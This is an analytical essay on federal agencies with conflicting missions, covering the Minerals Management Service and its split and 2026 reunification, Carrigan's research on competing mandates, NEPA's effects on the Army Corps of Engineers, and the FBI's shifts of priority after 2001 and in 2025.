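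Congress also rewarded leasing by letting the MMS offset part of its budget with the rent companies paid on their leases, much as timber sales helped fund the Forest Service. In the mid-1990s Congress came close to abolishing the agency. Then in 1995 it passed the Deepwater Royalty Relief Act, which excused companies from some royalties to encourage them to drill in deeper water. According to the Cato Institute, the agency's mission from then on was to lease more and bring in money, and the money would protect the agency as long as nothing went badly wrong.

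### What the national commission blamed

On 20 April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well under 5,000 feet of water. Eleven workers died, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf over the next three months. The MMS had approved BP's exploration plan and drilling permit without a thorough environmental review. It had also approved several later changes to the well's design, some of which may have made a blowout more likely.

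President Obama set up an inquiry that May under Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator, and William Reilly, who had run the Environmental Protection Agency under the first President Bush. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported in January 2011. It traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, and thought the mistakes serious enough to cast doubt on the whole industry's safety culture. It also blamed the government. Investment in safety had not kept up with the move into deep water, and companies and officials had grown complacent because no major crisis had occurred.

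The commissioners said that the MMS had from its creation a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" that conflicted sharply with its duty to keep drilling safe (Safety+Health, *Blame to go around*). At the report's launch, Graham said that three former MMS directors had described this conflict to the inquiry (transcript in E&E News, *Spill panel releases offshore drilling recommendations*, 2011). He concluded that revenue had consistently taken priority over safety. He also said that the department lacked the expertise to enforce its own rules and that its regulators were "consistently outmatched".

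Separating safety from revenue addresses only the first of these two complaints. An inspector who can't follow a drilling engineer's explanations will miss the same problems in a new bureau as in the old one.

The public heard more about a different failing. In 2008 the department's inspector general had reported that MMS employees took gifts from energy companies, steered contracts to favoured firms, and used drugs and had sex with company staff. The commission's chief counsel looked for a connection between this misconduct and the blowout and found no evidence of one, according to a passage reproduced on the blog Bud's Offshore Energy.

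### Three agencies in place of one

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the division of the MMS on 19 May 2010, without waiting for the commission and while the well was still leaking. He said that the agency's three missions conflicted. In June he temporarily renamed it the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement. By the start of October the royalty collectors had moved to a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue. A year later Salazar divided the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which inspected rigs and enforced the rules.

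The Interior Department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report* explains that the revenue office moved under the assistant secretary for budget and policy. Leasing and safety stayed together under the assistant secretary for land and minerals. Graham and Reilly thought the separation did not go far enough because the leasing and safety staff still answered to the same senior official, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. If that official wanted more drilling, the head of the safety bureau would still hear about it, as the head of the old MMS had.

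Salazar did this by order, as Watt had. POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, supported the division in testimony to Congress in July 2010 and asked for a statute to confirm it, but Congress never passed one.

Opinions of the new safety bureau varied. Donald Boesch, a scientist who had served on the national commission, told a House committee that the department had acted on many of the recommendations about conflicting incentives, and he credited the oil industry with setting up its own safety centre (Boesch 2013). Congress's auditor, by then called the Government Accountability Office, was much more critical in 2016. It concluded that reorganising the bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigation, environmental compliance and enforcement, and that the bureau still relied on accident investigation procedures from before the disaster.

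The department set stronger standards for controlling wells and for blowout preventers (the heavy valves that should seal a well in an emergency), required companies to run formal safety management systems, and brought in independent engineers to verify some equipment. An undivided MMS could have issued the same rules, and after 2010 it would probably have had to. The rules are therefore evidence that the disaster changed policy, but little evidence that dividing the agency did.

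Nor is it much comfort that no spill on this scale has followed. The MMS itself had gone 28 years without one.

### Carrigan's comparison of federal agencies

One disaster is weak evidence for a general rule about agencies, so Carrigan set out to test the rule on a larger sample. His 2012 dissertation and 2017 book compare regulators that also have a major non-regulatory job with agencies that have only one kind of job.

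His measure came from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, with which George W. Bush's budget office graded nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and gave each agency an average score from 0 to 100. The combined regulators scored 32 per cent lower on average than other regulators and 17 per cent lower than agencies that did not regulate, by the Cato Institute's summary. (Together the two figures imply that regulators with no other job did best of all.)

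The gap is large, but the evidence has problems. The executive branch graded its own programmes. Carrigan concedes this, but answers that the scores show no obvious bias and cover almost the whole government. The scores also reflect how well a programme met its goals, whatever those goals were, so an agency could score well by efficiently enforcing a bad rule. Finally, politicians don't combine jobs at random, and may tend to combine those that are already hard to do. If so, splitting an agency would not close the whole gap.

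Carrigan also used a survey of federal employees to find out why the combined regulators did worse. Public administration scholars had long suspected that "goal ambiguity" was to blame. Staff at an agency with several missions may be unsure how their own work serves its goals. The survey answers supported this explanation, and goal ambiguity accounted for some of the poor performance.

His article *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) narrows the finding. Agencies with more programmes did perform worse, but largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people. An agency struggles when it must both support and restrain the same people, because its staff can't tell which task comes first. On this account, an agency that funds farmers and polices their pesticide use faces much more conflict than one that funds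 farmers and inspects restaurants.

The MMS clearly belonged to the second type. It sold leases to oil companies in the hope that they would produce, then had to restrain how they did it. Royalty collection is harder to classify, because taking money from companies doesn't exactly support them, but the MMS collected more when they pumped more.

### Why dividing an agency can cost more than it gains

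So far, Carrigan's evidence supports the decision to break up the MMS. But he uses the MMS as his main case for arguing that combining conflicting missions in one agency can be better than dividing them between agencies.

Carrigan starts by distinguishing goals from tasks. Producing oil and preventing blowouts are goals in tension, but the tasks that serve them overlap. The government has to understand the geology of a site to judge what a lease is worth, and the pressure in the same rock largely determines whether a well design is safe. In the multitask model, such tasks are complements and belong together. Carrigan thinks scholars of goal ambiguity missed this because they treated goals and tasks as the same thing.

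After 2011, a company that wanted to drill submitted its exploration plan to the leasing bureau and its drilling permit application to the safety bureau. The National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore developers, complained that two overlapping agencies produced inconsistencies and delays. The industry has an obvious interest in avoiding delay, and safety review requires some. But inconsistency can also be dangerous if the officials reviewing the plan know something about the site that the engineers reviewing the well never learn.

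An agency can also keep conflicting jobs apart without a formal division. The MMS had done so with its royalty collectors, who worked mostly in Colorado, while the largest group of offshore staff worked in Louisiana. An inspector in New Orleans seems unlikely to go easy on a rig to please an accountant near Denver whom they had never met. But as Carrigan points out, such a barrier also blocks the contact that is supposed to benefit a combined agency.

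Carrigan's most damaging point against the usual story is that the MMS may have favoured drilling because elected politicians and much of the public wanted it to. The Exxon Valdez tanker had spilled about 250,000 barrels of oil in Alaska in 1989, but the alarm faded and pressure for development grew. The royalty relief act fits this account well. Congress gave up revenue to get more wells drilled, and it would have wanted the same priority from any agency it put in charge. President Obama and members of Congress generally praised the MMS before the Deepwater Horizon spill and criticised its design afterwards.

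His last reason is that a combined agency may adapt better when circumstances change, because it can adjust both missions at once. He built a formal model in which a politician decides whether to combine two functions, weighing the confusion this causes against the coordination it allows.

An example with invented numbers, simpler than his model, illustrates the choice. Suppose that two separate agencies, one responsible for development and the other for safety, each have an independent 80 per cent chance of success. Both goals then succeed 64 per cent of the time. In a combined agency, confusion cuts the chance of each to 75 per cent, but the staff coordinate, so the goals tend to succeed together, and both do so 68 per cent of the time. A politician who values oil and safety equally, and counts getting only one as a failure, should combine the agencies. Someone who mainly wants to avoid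 a blowout should keep them apart, because safety then succeeds 80 per cent of the time instead of 75.

Carrigan uses "better" to mean better for someone pursuing both missions, so his conclusion can be true even if safety gets worse.

### The two accounts compared

Carrigan and the national commission disagree less than it first appears. The commission wanted a regulator with political autonomy and technical expertise as well as a new structure, and it warned against blaming a complex failure on any single misstep. Carrigan agrees that combining missions does harm on average. They differ on how much the MMS's structure contributed to the failure, and on whether dividing the agency was the right remedy.

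The former directors' testimony is the best evidence against him. The separation between Colorado and Louisiana shielded inspectors from the royalty collectors, but the director was still responsible for both and had to defend both budgets in Congress. If the conflict did its damage through top-level decisions about hiring and rules, it does not matter that the staff below rarely met. But directors who presided over a failure may prefer to blame their agency's design, and pressure from politicians who wanted oil could have led to the same decisions. The testimony is not enough to separate the effects of the conflict from those of political pressure, and Biber could not separate them for the Forest Service either.

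Carrigan's argument about expertise seems stronger. The division did not in itself train any engineers, and it created two sets of managers and two computer systems in a small agency that already struggled to recruit.

His strongest point against the division is that leasing and safety involve overlapping tasks. But his findings also give a reason to divide them, because these two jobs required the MMS to support and restrain the same companies. Whether to divide them depends on which effect is larger, and neither his survey of agencies nor the commission's inquiry measured that for offshore drilling.

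### The merger of 2026

The division lasted almost fifteen years. The first Trump administration attempted a similar merger without success, according to Oil & Gas 360's *Trump administration to reunite offshore drilling agencies split after Deepwater Horizon spill*. In 2023, the Biden administration strengthened the division by moving responsibility for safety at offshore wind farms from the leasing bureau to the safety bureau.

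On 3 April 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum announced that he would combine the two bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. His department said the change would increase efficiency and speed up drilling permits (AP, *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies*, 2026). On 8 July senior Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate whether the department was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety (Northey and Stevenson, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). Burgum signed the order on 10 July. People who had investigated offshore regulation after the 2010 disaster warned that safety could suffer.

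Some supporters of the merger gave less partisan reasons. The energy lawyer Jim Noe said in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026) that people had discussed reuniting the bureaus ever since the split, and that the aim was efficiency rather than a favour to oil companies.

Burgum's order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, makes much the same case for coordination as Carrigan. It cites duplicate executives, administration and computer systems in two bureaus that already shared regional offices in three states. It keeps every existing safety rule in force and requires the new agency's director to expand and modernise inspections and report on them within a year. The department oversaw nearly 1,300 offshore structures in 2025, and inspectors carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures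 that year, so visits were frequent, though the count alone doesn't show how much inspectors found.

The order's account of the disaster's history is less reliable. It states that reviews blamed operational failures by companies and did not identify any organisational deficiencies in the MMS as a root cause. This fairly reflects the commission's account of the immediate causes, but the commission also called for "fundamental reform" in the structure of the regulator.

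Burgum left the revenue office separate to avoid conflicts of interest, but he removed the separation between officials who want companies to drill and officials who must sometimes stop them. This is a curious choice in light of Carrigan's work. The separation he removed was probably more important for safety, because royalty collectors had sat far from the inspectors even inside the MMS.

Pressure on the first group has also grown. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska over the coming decades (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*), and anyone can check whether that target is met. According to the order, the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

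Two cabinet secretaries built this regulator by order, and a third, Burgum, took it apart the same way, without needing a vote. Congress separated the nuclear regulator by statute, which is a large part of why that separation still stands.

The order gives the new director nine months to organize the agency, and much will depend on the structure they choose. It calls for "clear internal lines of authority" for safety enforcement but does not say that the head of safety may overrule the head of leasing. When the bureaus were separate, a leasing official who disliked a safety objection had to persuade another bureau or take the dispute to the assistant secretary. The director can now settle it inside the agency without anyone outside learning of the objection.

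## The Army Corps of Engineers and environmental review

Congress tried to change the Army Corps of Engineers from within, without dividing it or moving it to another department. Its means was the environmental studies that Congress has required of every federal agency since 1970.

The Corps belongs to the Defense Department, but it also builds dams, levees and waterways for civilian use. Andrews (1976), in *Agency Responses to NEPA*, reports that it had 30,000 staff, nearly all civilians, working under about 250 engineer officers. Most of its professionals were civil engineers, and 60 per cent of its $1.3 billion budget in 1971 was for construction. The Defense Department left the Corps's civilian work largely alone because it had little to do with defence.

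Congress strongly supported the programme, partly because the Corps could build in any state or district. The Corps usually had a backlog of several hundred projects that Congress had authorised but not yet funded, so it could move one up the list when political demand changed. Each project's expected benefits had to exceed its costs. Engineers could put a dollar figure on flood damage prevented or electricity sold much more easily than on a wild river, so the calculation tended to favour building.

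### What the act required

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) on 1 January 1970. Before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, an agency must write a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives, get comments from other agencies with relevant expertise, and make the statement public. The agency may then choose even the most harmful option, because the act prescribes a process and does not require particular results, as the Supreme Court said in 1989.

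The act created a Council on Environmental Quality to advise the president and oversee the new duty, but judges did much of the enforcement. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against the Atomic Energy Commission in the Calvert Cliffs case, holding that an agency could not just add a statement to a finished plan and had to use the analysis in making its decision. Other courts applied the act to projects that Congress had authorised before 1970 and that agencies were still planning or building, which exposed much of the Corps' existing work to challenge.

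### How a study could change a dam

The Corps sent its field offices detailed instructions in April 1970 and asked Congress for money and people to carry them out. Its director of civil works, Major General Frank Koisch, told a House committee in 1971 that the act had given the Corps its first real authority to spend time and money on the environment. Until then, he said, economic development and the benefit-cost ratio had been "the be-all-and-end-all". By the late 1970s the agency employed biologists, wildlife managers, hydrologists and environmental lawyers, according to a Corps pamphlet.

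Other agencies then commented on the Corps's statements. The Environmental Protection Agency has a separate legal duty to review other agencies' statements, and wildlife agencies were already advising the Corps on dams before NEPA. Randolph and Ortolano's *Effect of NEPA on the Corps of Engineers' New Melones Project* describes how the Corps responded to that earlier advice at a large dam on California's Stanislaus River. The Corps agreed to release water for fish downstream and to acquire more land for wildlife. By 1970 it had not acted on a request to preserve 3,400 acres of riverside habitat below the dam.

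Opponents dissatisfied with an environmental statement could sue. At New Melones the Corps began a $26 million tunnel in 1970 but did not complete its environmental statement until May 1972. By then rafting on the stretch of river above the dam had grown almost tenfold in four years, and many more people wanted to save it. The Environmental Defense Fund's suit was before a federal court in June 1972 and an appeals court in November 1973. Randolph and Ortolano found evidence that the review process led to some design changes. But in 1975 the Corps was still building a reservoir of 2.4 million acre-feet, the size Congress had approved in 1962.

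Other suits lasted years. *A NEPA Settlement* (Davis, 1975) describes a dispute over a dam in North Carolina that went on for two and a half years before the parties agreed on a judgment. The Corps began its Wallisville project in Texas in 1966, and in 1986 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas was still considering whether the Corps had complied with the act (*Sierra Club v. Froehlke*).

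A judge could stop a project for an inadequate environmental study, but not for the harm the project would do. The Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway was going to stop 140 miles of river and 170 miles of tributaries from flowing freely. In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Corps of Engineers* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi nevertheless lifted its injunction and dismissed the case.

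Long lawsuits were rare. Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported in 1977 that lawsuits under the act had delayed few projects nationwide and none of the 29 it examined. Writing the statements took about 0.1 per cent of those projects' cost. The courts probably influenced the Corps mostly through the threat of a suit. A manager who might lose years to an injunction has good reason to hire a biologist whose work will stand up to cross-examination, and to listen if the biologist says an analysis is too weak to defend.

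Agencies can also avoid the full statement by adding enough protection to a project to stay below the threshold for one. Biber's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (Legal Planet, 2025) attributes this observation to the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen. In 2002 agencies were producing about 500 full statements a year and some 50,000 shorter assessments. The added protection is usually good for the environment, though an agency may also avoid useful work, such as managing forests to reduce the risk of fire.

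### Did the Corps change?

The Corps' pamphlet reports that the Corps had modified a third of 500 projects that it was building or about to build. In about a third of the 200 planning studies examined, the Corps had significantly changed the final proposal to reduce environmental damage. The pamphlet also quotes the Council on Environmental Quality, which said in 1976 that the Corps had dropped more than a dozen proposed projects because its own studies, rather than lawsuits, had revealed serious harm. Another eleven projects were on hold until their studies were complete.

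These numbers come from an agency defending its record and from the council that oversaw the act. "Modified" can also mean anything from moving a road to shrinking a reservoir. The cancelled projects are better evidence, because the Corps had wanted to build them, but there were only a dozen, compared with a backlog of several hundred.

Two books examine the change in more depth. *Can Organizations Change?* (1979), by Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber, uses case studies of the Corps, and Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) compares the Corps with the Forest Service. Biber relied on both when he assessed the act.

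Mazmanian and Nienaber found that the Corps was among the quickest federal agencies to implement the act. It hired non-engineers for new environmental units. But many of these units had little or no influence on which projects the agency pursued, and mainly existed to get projects through review. Some offices gave the work to outside consultants, so few new people or ideas entered the agency. Mazmanian and Nienaber concluded that the Corps had changed its approach to development slightly but was still mainly interested in large construction.

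Taylor was somewhat more hopeful. The number of environmental specialists at both agencies was already rising, and he found that NEPA accelerated the rise. He thought the act's greatest success was placing people who cared about the neglected goal inside each agency. Their influence depended on outside pressure, and the published studies gave outsiders information they could use to apply it. An agency biologist who warned about a fishery could be overruled in a meeting, but the warning was harder to ignore if an environmental group might read it and use it in court.

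Taylor also found that the process tended to help the environment where this cost the project least, and he doubted whether the process had improved the Corps' decisions overall. Other agencies often softened their comments, because even the Environmental Protection Agency was reluctant to criticise fellow agencies harshly.

### The case that it was paperwork

Sceptics go further and argue that agencies learned to write the studies but kept building the same kinds of projects. Andrews, who compared the Corps with the Soil Conservation Service, concluded that neither had made many substantive changes to proposed water projects as a direct result of NEPA. A common explanation is that agencies often began the study after committing to a project, so the alternatives in it were mainly for show. The Council on Environmental Quality largely agreed in a review of NEPA's first 25 years, which found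 that agencies "virtually ignored" the act when they formulated specific policies.

The Corps' later record also gives the sceptics some support. *Breaking The Golden Rule* recounts that President Carter proposed to kill as many as eighty Corps projects at the start of his term, arguing that their benefits did not justify their costs. Seven years of environmental studies had not removed these projects from the Corps' plans. The Congressional Research Service (2001) reported that environmentalists and some fiscal conservatives still thought many Corps projects did significant environmental damage for little economic benefit.

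The size of NEPA's effect will remain uncertain because we can't observe the 1970s without it. The Corps says it had begun protecting wetlands before the act, and in 1969 it refused a developer permission to fill a Florida marsh for a trailer park. But the Corps sacrificed little by refusing, because the trailer park was someone else's project. Giving up its own dams was harder, and the evidence suggests it made many small concessions and a few large ones. The act was much more effective at getting agencies to do environmental studies. The Corps wrote them, and within a few years its instructions for them were among the best in the government.

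### Why a conservation agency was slower

Andrews's comparison of the Corps with the Soil Conservation Service is the best evidence on what drove the Corps. The Service, part of the Agriculture Department, also built dams and lined stream channels with concrete. It took two or three years longer than the Corps to change, even though its mission of conserving soil and water and its wider range of professional staff made it look easier to redirect. It said that NEPA merely reinforced what it already did, and for at least two years it asked for no extra money or staff. In 1974 it finally rewrote its goals to give environmental quality equal weight and began training more than 400 key employees in ecology.

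Andrews stresses that the Corps faced much stronger outside pressure than the Soil Conservation Service did. Environmental groups also criticised the Service for damaging streams, but farm organisations and individual members of Congress protected it. He found that the Corps rarely made significant changes to existing projects without pressure from outside the federal government. This is hard to reconcile with the council's statement that more than a dozen projects were stopped without litigation, unless the prospect of a suit or a public fight was enough pressure. The comparison also covers only two agencies, and the Corps had more money and freedom to respond. Still, the Corps changed first even though its old mission conflicted more with the new goal, which is the opposite of what one would expect if mission or professional training had determined the outcome.

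### The courts step back

The outside pressure has now weakened. In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, following an order from President Trump, announced it was withdrawing the regulations that told all federal agencies how to carry out NEPA. The withdrawal took effect in April and left agencies to write their own procedures. The duties to write a statement and to consult other agencies survived because they are in the act itself. But the arrangement now resembles that of the early 1970s, when the council issued only guidelines, agencies interpreted most of the act for themselves, and the Corps and the Soil Conservation Service diverged.

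On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah to carry crude oil, after a study that ran to more than 3,600 pages with its supporting documents. An appeals court held that the board should have looked harder at the extra drilling the railway would bring and at pollution from refining the oil on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the appeals court had not deferred enough to the board, and that the board did not have to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway. Three of the eight justices agreed with the result in a separate opinion.

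The *Texas Law Review* essay *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* points out that environmental groups had lost every earlier NEPA case in the Supreme Court too. In all eighteen cases, the Court reversed a lower court that had ruled in their favour. Enforcement had therefore always depended on the lower courts, which must now accept an agency's choices about the scope and detail of a study if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Even when a study is defective, a judge need not cancel the approval while the agency corrects it, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. The Corps therefore has less reason to fear that a lawsuit will halt construction, which had been its most serious legal risk.

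Supporters of the decision think the lower courts had gone far beyond the law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, argues that judges turned a modest duty to consider the environment into years of delay for worthwhile projects, and the Cato Institute makes a similar case. The *Texas Law Review* essay objects that the justices cited no authority for their claim that NEPA had left the country with fewer railways, homes and jobs. The complaint about delay has some basis, since full statements had come to average more than 600 pages and take four to five years. In 2023 Congress set general limits of 150 pages and two years.

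Information about a project's wider effects may be the first thing lost. Some early opponents of New Melones worried that a proposed canal, fed by the reservoir, might divert fresh water from the Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta. A different agency would have built the canal, at another time and place. After *Seven County*, an agency planning such a dam could probably leave the canal out of its study, and few judges would object. Officials could then truthfully say that their study had found no harm to the delta.

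Agencies also have less reason to make concessions. As an invented example, suppose a full statement costs $2 million and brings a one-in-four chance of a lawsuit that would cost $20 million in delay. A manager who only wants to save money would spend up to $7 million on protecting fish to avoid both. If the chance of a lawsuit falls to one in twenty, the manager would spend at most $3 million. The agency's biologists may still work there and may recommend the same protection, but their managers have less to lose by refusing it.

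A court can still strike down a decision as arbitrary if the agency ignored serious harm that its own study found, and other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, limit what an agency may do in addition to requiring study. The Corps has also changed since 1970 in a way that depends less on judges. It took on projects to restore damaged environments, which gave its engineers construction work and let members of Congress deliver projects to their constituents. Restoration should be the safest part of the added environmental goal because it fits the Corps' old priority, while advice to build a smaller dam, or none, is the most vulnerable part.

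## The FBI's turn to counterterrorism after 2001

Congress and the courts pressed the Corps of Engineers to change, but the change at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) came from its own director, Robert Mueller. Eight months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he made counterterrorism the bureau's first priority. Congress later wrote parts of the change into law.

The FBI had already made terrorism a priority in 1982, under Director William Webster. A 1998 strategic plan set the goal of stopping terrorist operations before they happened, but the Bureau never carried it out. In *The FBI*, the report of a review that Congress had ordered, Hoffman, Meese and Roemer (2015) mention competing demands on the leadership, reluctance in the Justice Department, inattentive congressional overseers and the difficulty of changing an agency whose field offices held most of the power. Their evidence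 on this point is anecdotal.

The head of each of the FBI's 56 field offices had sole control of that office's terrorism cases. The Bureau measured success in arrests and indictments, and its agents concentrated on closing criminal cases. Intelligence analysts, who combine scattered reports to assess threats, ranked as support staff. By 2000 the Bureau had officially made terrorism its top priority, but three-quarters of its field agent positions were for criminal work.

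Before the attacks, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2005) found that the Bureau had failed to fully evaluate, investigate or share the warning. The warning described no chargeable crime, so an agency organised around cases had no obvious way to handle it.

### Mueller's new priorities

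In May 2002 Mueller issued a ranked list of ten priorities. Preventing a terrorist attack came first, countering foreign spies second and cybercrime third, while violent crime was eighth. He also moved more than 500 agents out of criminal work, 400 of them from drug cases, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization* (2004). Drug work lost the most agents, partly because the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) did it too. The FBI had long avoided drug cases, by Wilson's account, and had taken them up only later.

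FBI headquarters took charge of terrorism investigations. Field office heads could no longer move agents off these investigations, and their staff had to investigate every terrorism lead and report the result to headquarters. Every field office also got a joint task force with other agencies and local police.

The Bureau's budget rose from $3.81 billion in fiscal year 2001 to $8.12 billion in 2012, not adjusted for inflation. The authorised number of counterterrorism staff doubled between 2000 and 2005, and the intelligence workforce eventually tripled. This growth made the change easier because Mueller did not have to take every new post from another programme.

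In 2004 the 9/11 Commission considered whether to give domestic intelligence to a new agency modelled on Britain's MI5, but decided against it. The FBI already knew how to collect sensitive intelligence within the law and had many of the people a new agency would need, and terrorism cases often ended in prosecutions anyway. Building a new agency would also have distracted senior officials while the threat was high. The commission instead asked the FBI to develop a specialised national security workforce, and that December Congress required the FBI to have an intelligence directorate and a career service for intelligence staff.

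A presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction argued in March 2005 that the head of the new directorate lacked authority over operations. It wanted a single official to run intelligence, counterterrorism and counterintelligence together. President Bush ordered the change in June, and the FBI set up its National Security Branch. But Hoffman and colleagues point out that the merger also put the head of intelligence one level lower in the FBI's hierarchy. The branch's first chief was an agent whose entire FBI experience was in criminal investigation.

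### What the new priority displaced

The field offices moved more agents to counterterrorism than Mueller had planned. The inspector general's office found that the Bureau allocated 2,811 field agents to terrorism and related national security work for fiscal 2003, but 3,656 worked on it. Criminal work had 879 fewer agents than planned. Headquarters had told the offices to leave no terrorism matter unaddressed, without limiting how many agents they could use.

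A second audit, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), compared the FBI's criminal investigations before the attacks with those in 2004.

| FBI criminal work | Fiscal 2000 | Fiscal 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents working on traditional crime | 6,664 | 4,474 | −33% |
| Criminal cases opened | 62,782 | 34,451 | −45% |
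| Violent crime cases opened | 32,535 | 17,299 | −47% |
| Financial crime cases opened | 17,402 | 10,463 | −40% |
| Drug matters sent to federal prosecutors | 3,292 | 1,699 | −48% |
| Agents on bank fraud under $100,000 | 111 | 20 | −82% |

Cases fell faster than agents partly because the Bureau dropped small cases and kept large ones. It concentrated on major drug organisations, and it put more agents on corporate fraud, its top priority in financial crime. The count of cases therefore overstates the loss somewhat. But public corruption, which ranked above all other criminal work, also lost agents, and the Bureau had to review whether its field offices were taking it seriously. (It told the auditors that this work had recovered in 2005.)

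Other agencies filled only part of the gap. The DEA and the federal firearms bureau together sent prosecutors 558 more drug matters in 2004 than in 2000, about a third of the drop in FBI referrals. Nobody took over much of the work on small bank frauds, and several local police officials said many of these crimes were going unaddressed.

It is less clear how much this harmed the public. Between 5 and 9 per cent of the state and local police agencies that answered the auditors' survey reported damage to their work, depending on the type of crime. But only about a third of the agencies replied, and officials raised more concerns in interviews than the survey had suggested. GAO's *FBI Transformation* (2004) called the data on traditional crime enforcement inconclusive.

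The Bureau shifted towards prevention, whereas Biber's argument would lead one to expect a shift towards criminal cases, which are easily counted. The attacks had changed what the Bureau's leaders stood to lose. Mueller now helped brief the president every day, and headquarters had found that it could measure counterterrorism work too, by counting leads. The Bureau clearly did the new work. When counterterrorism and older work needed the same agents, it assigned them to counterterrorism, even when that meant departing from its own staffing plan.

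### Why the habits changed more slowly

The number of leads doesn't show whether anyone understood them. In December 2008 Nidal Hasan, a US Army major, emailed Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical cleric whom the FBI was investigating. The FBI's Washington field office looked into Hasan, decided that the contact was not improper and closed the matter. The San Diego task force asked for interviews, but the Washington office declined. The task force asked twice more, then gave up without taking the request to headquarters. In November 2009 Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas.

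The Bureau had followed up this lead, as its rules required. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins concluded in 2011 that division among the field offices and too little use of intelligence analysis had hampered the Bureau. Both problems predated the 2002 reforms.

Hoffman and colleagues studied Fort Hood and four other terrorist plots or attacks since 2008. In none of the five had an informant alerted the FBI to the plotters. In one case, the FBI arrested Najibullah Zazi before he could bomb the New York subway, after a tip from outside the Bureau. Hoffman and colleagues do not claim that better informants or analysts would have stopped the attacks.

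The 2015 report describes an FBI that had gained much more money, staff and formal structure, but had made much slower progress in analysis and analysts' careers. Analysts in field offices mostly supported individual cases and did little work on wider threats. Many lacked enough secure office space to read other intelligence agencies' material at their desks. The Bureau had never promoted or hired an analyst above the rank of deputy assistant director. In its own intelligence strategy, the Bureau did not expect to break down the cultural barrier between agents and analysts until 2017, sixteen years after the attacks.

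The FBI had become much better at sharing information with other agencies, though it had improved less with local police. Its computers had also held it back. It spent $170 million on a case file system that it then scrapped, and the replacement did not reach every employee until July 2012.

The Bureau had also begun to measure its intelligence work. In fiscal 2012 it distributed 95 per cent of its intelligence products on time, but only 48 per cent were rated "good" or "excellent" on all four standards of analysis. Field staff told the reviewers that working on threats outside the top bands of the annual ranking would hurt their performance ratings. The reviewers thought this system had made the FBI slower than other intelligence agencies to prepare for foreign fighters in Syria. Terrorism had become the Bureau's main job, but staff neglected the parts of it that the ratings left out, as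 Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

Repeated reorganisation made some of this worse. The official who led one of Mueller's later reform teams recalled that employees had seen so many initiatives that they thought of each new one, "This too shall pass." Some field office leaders pushed hard for the new approach, while others quietly resisted it.

The 9/11 Commission feared that the FBI might drift back to lower-priority criminal cases, and Hoffman and colleagues judged that fear justified. The FBI's director had appointed them, and their staff reported administratively to the FBI, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

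Mueller could order agents transferred to counterterrorism, but they had trained throughout their careers to build cases for court. Changing what they noticed and whose advice they took depended on training, promotions and the attitudes of dozens of field office heads. The Corps of Engineers had the same difficulty after it hired biologists.

### The move to immigration enforcement

Terrorism remained the FBI's top priority under James Comey, who succeeded Mueller in 2013. In 2014, Comey also raised the rank of the bureau's head of intelligence.

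President Trump's second administration then redirected the Bureau again. Kash Patel, whom Trump chose as director in 2025, gave higher priority to violent crime, illegal immigration and drug trafficking. He and his deputy called this a return to the Bureau's "roots", according to The Latin Times' *Senate Democrats Say Bondi, Patel Redirected 9,000 FBI Workers*. The description fits violent crime but not immigration, which is mainly the job of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the border agencies. The FBI had traditionally helped when an immigration case overlapped with a criminal one.

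Counts of the FBI agents working on immigration differ. In October 2025 the Washington Post, using FBI data from Senator Mark Warner, reported that nearly a quarter of the Bureau's roughly 13,000 agents were on immigration enforcement, and over 40 per cent in some large offices. The New Republic's *Trump's FBI Reassigned a Quarter of Entire Agency onto Immigration* relays a much higher count that The Intercept published later. By that count, the number of agents working on immigration rose from 279 before January 2025 to more than 6,500 by September, and 9,161 of the Bureau's 38,000 employees worked on it during those nine months.

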